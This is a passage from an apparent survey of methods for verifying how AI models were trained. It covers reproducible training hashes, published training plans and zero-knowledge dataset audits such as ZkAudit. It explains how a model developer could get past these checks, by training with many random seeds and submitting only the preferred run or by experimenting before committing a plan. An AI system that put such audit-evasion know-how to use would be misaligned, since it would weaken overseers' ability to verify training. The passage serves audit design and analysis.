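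Exact reproducibility makes undisclosed data easier to detect, because even one extra example would normally change the weights and therefore the hash. Donaghy and colleagues say their method lets auditors know exactly which data may have biased the model. Someone still has to search that data for problems, and reading all 332 million documents in the OPEN-1B dataset is impractical.

The choice of settings raises a similar problem. A prover could train many models with different random seeds and submit only the one it prefers, with an accurate log. Nguyen and colleagues require the prover to publish its full training plan before the run it wants checked, and keep a record of rejected attempts. But the prover can experiment freely before publishing the plan, and their system does not check how the prover chose its settings.

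Private training data are even harder to check. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme requires the prover to trust the verifier with its weights and training data. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this requirement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the prover commits to its dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. An auditor can later ask about the data, such as how many examples came from a particular source, and receive a proven answer without seeing the examples, but the auditor must still know which questions to ask.
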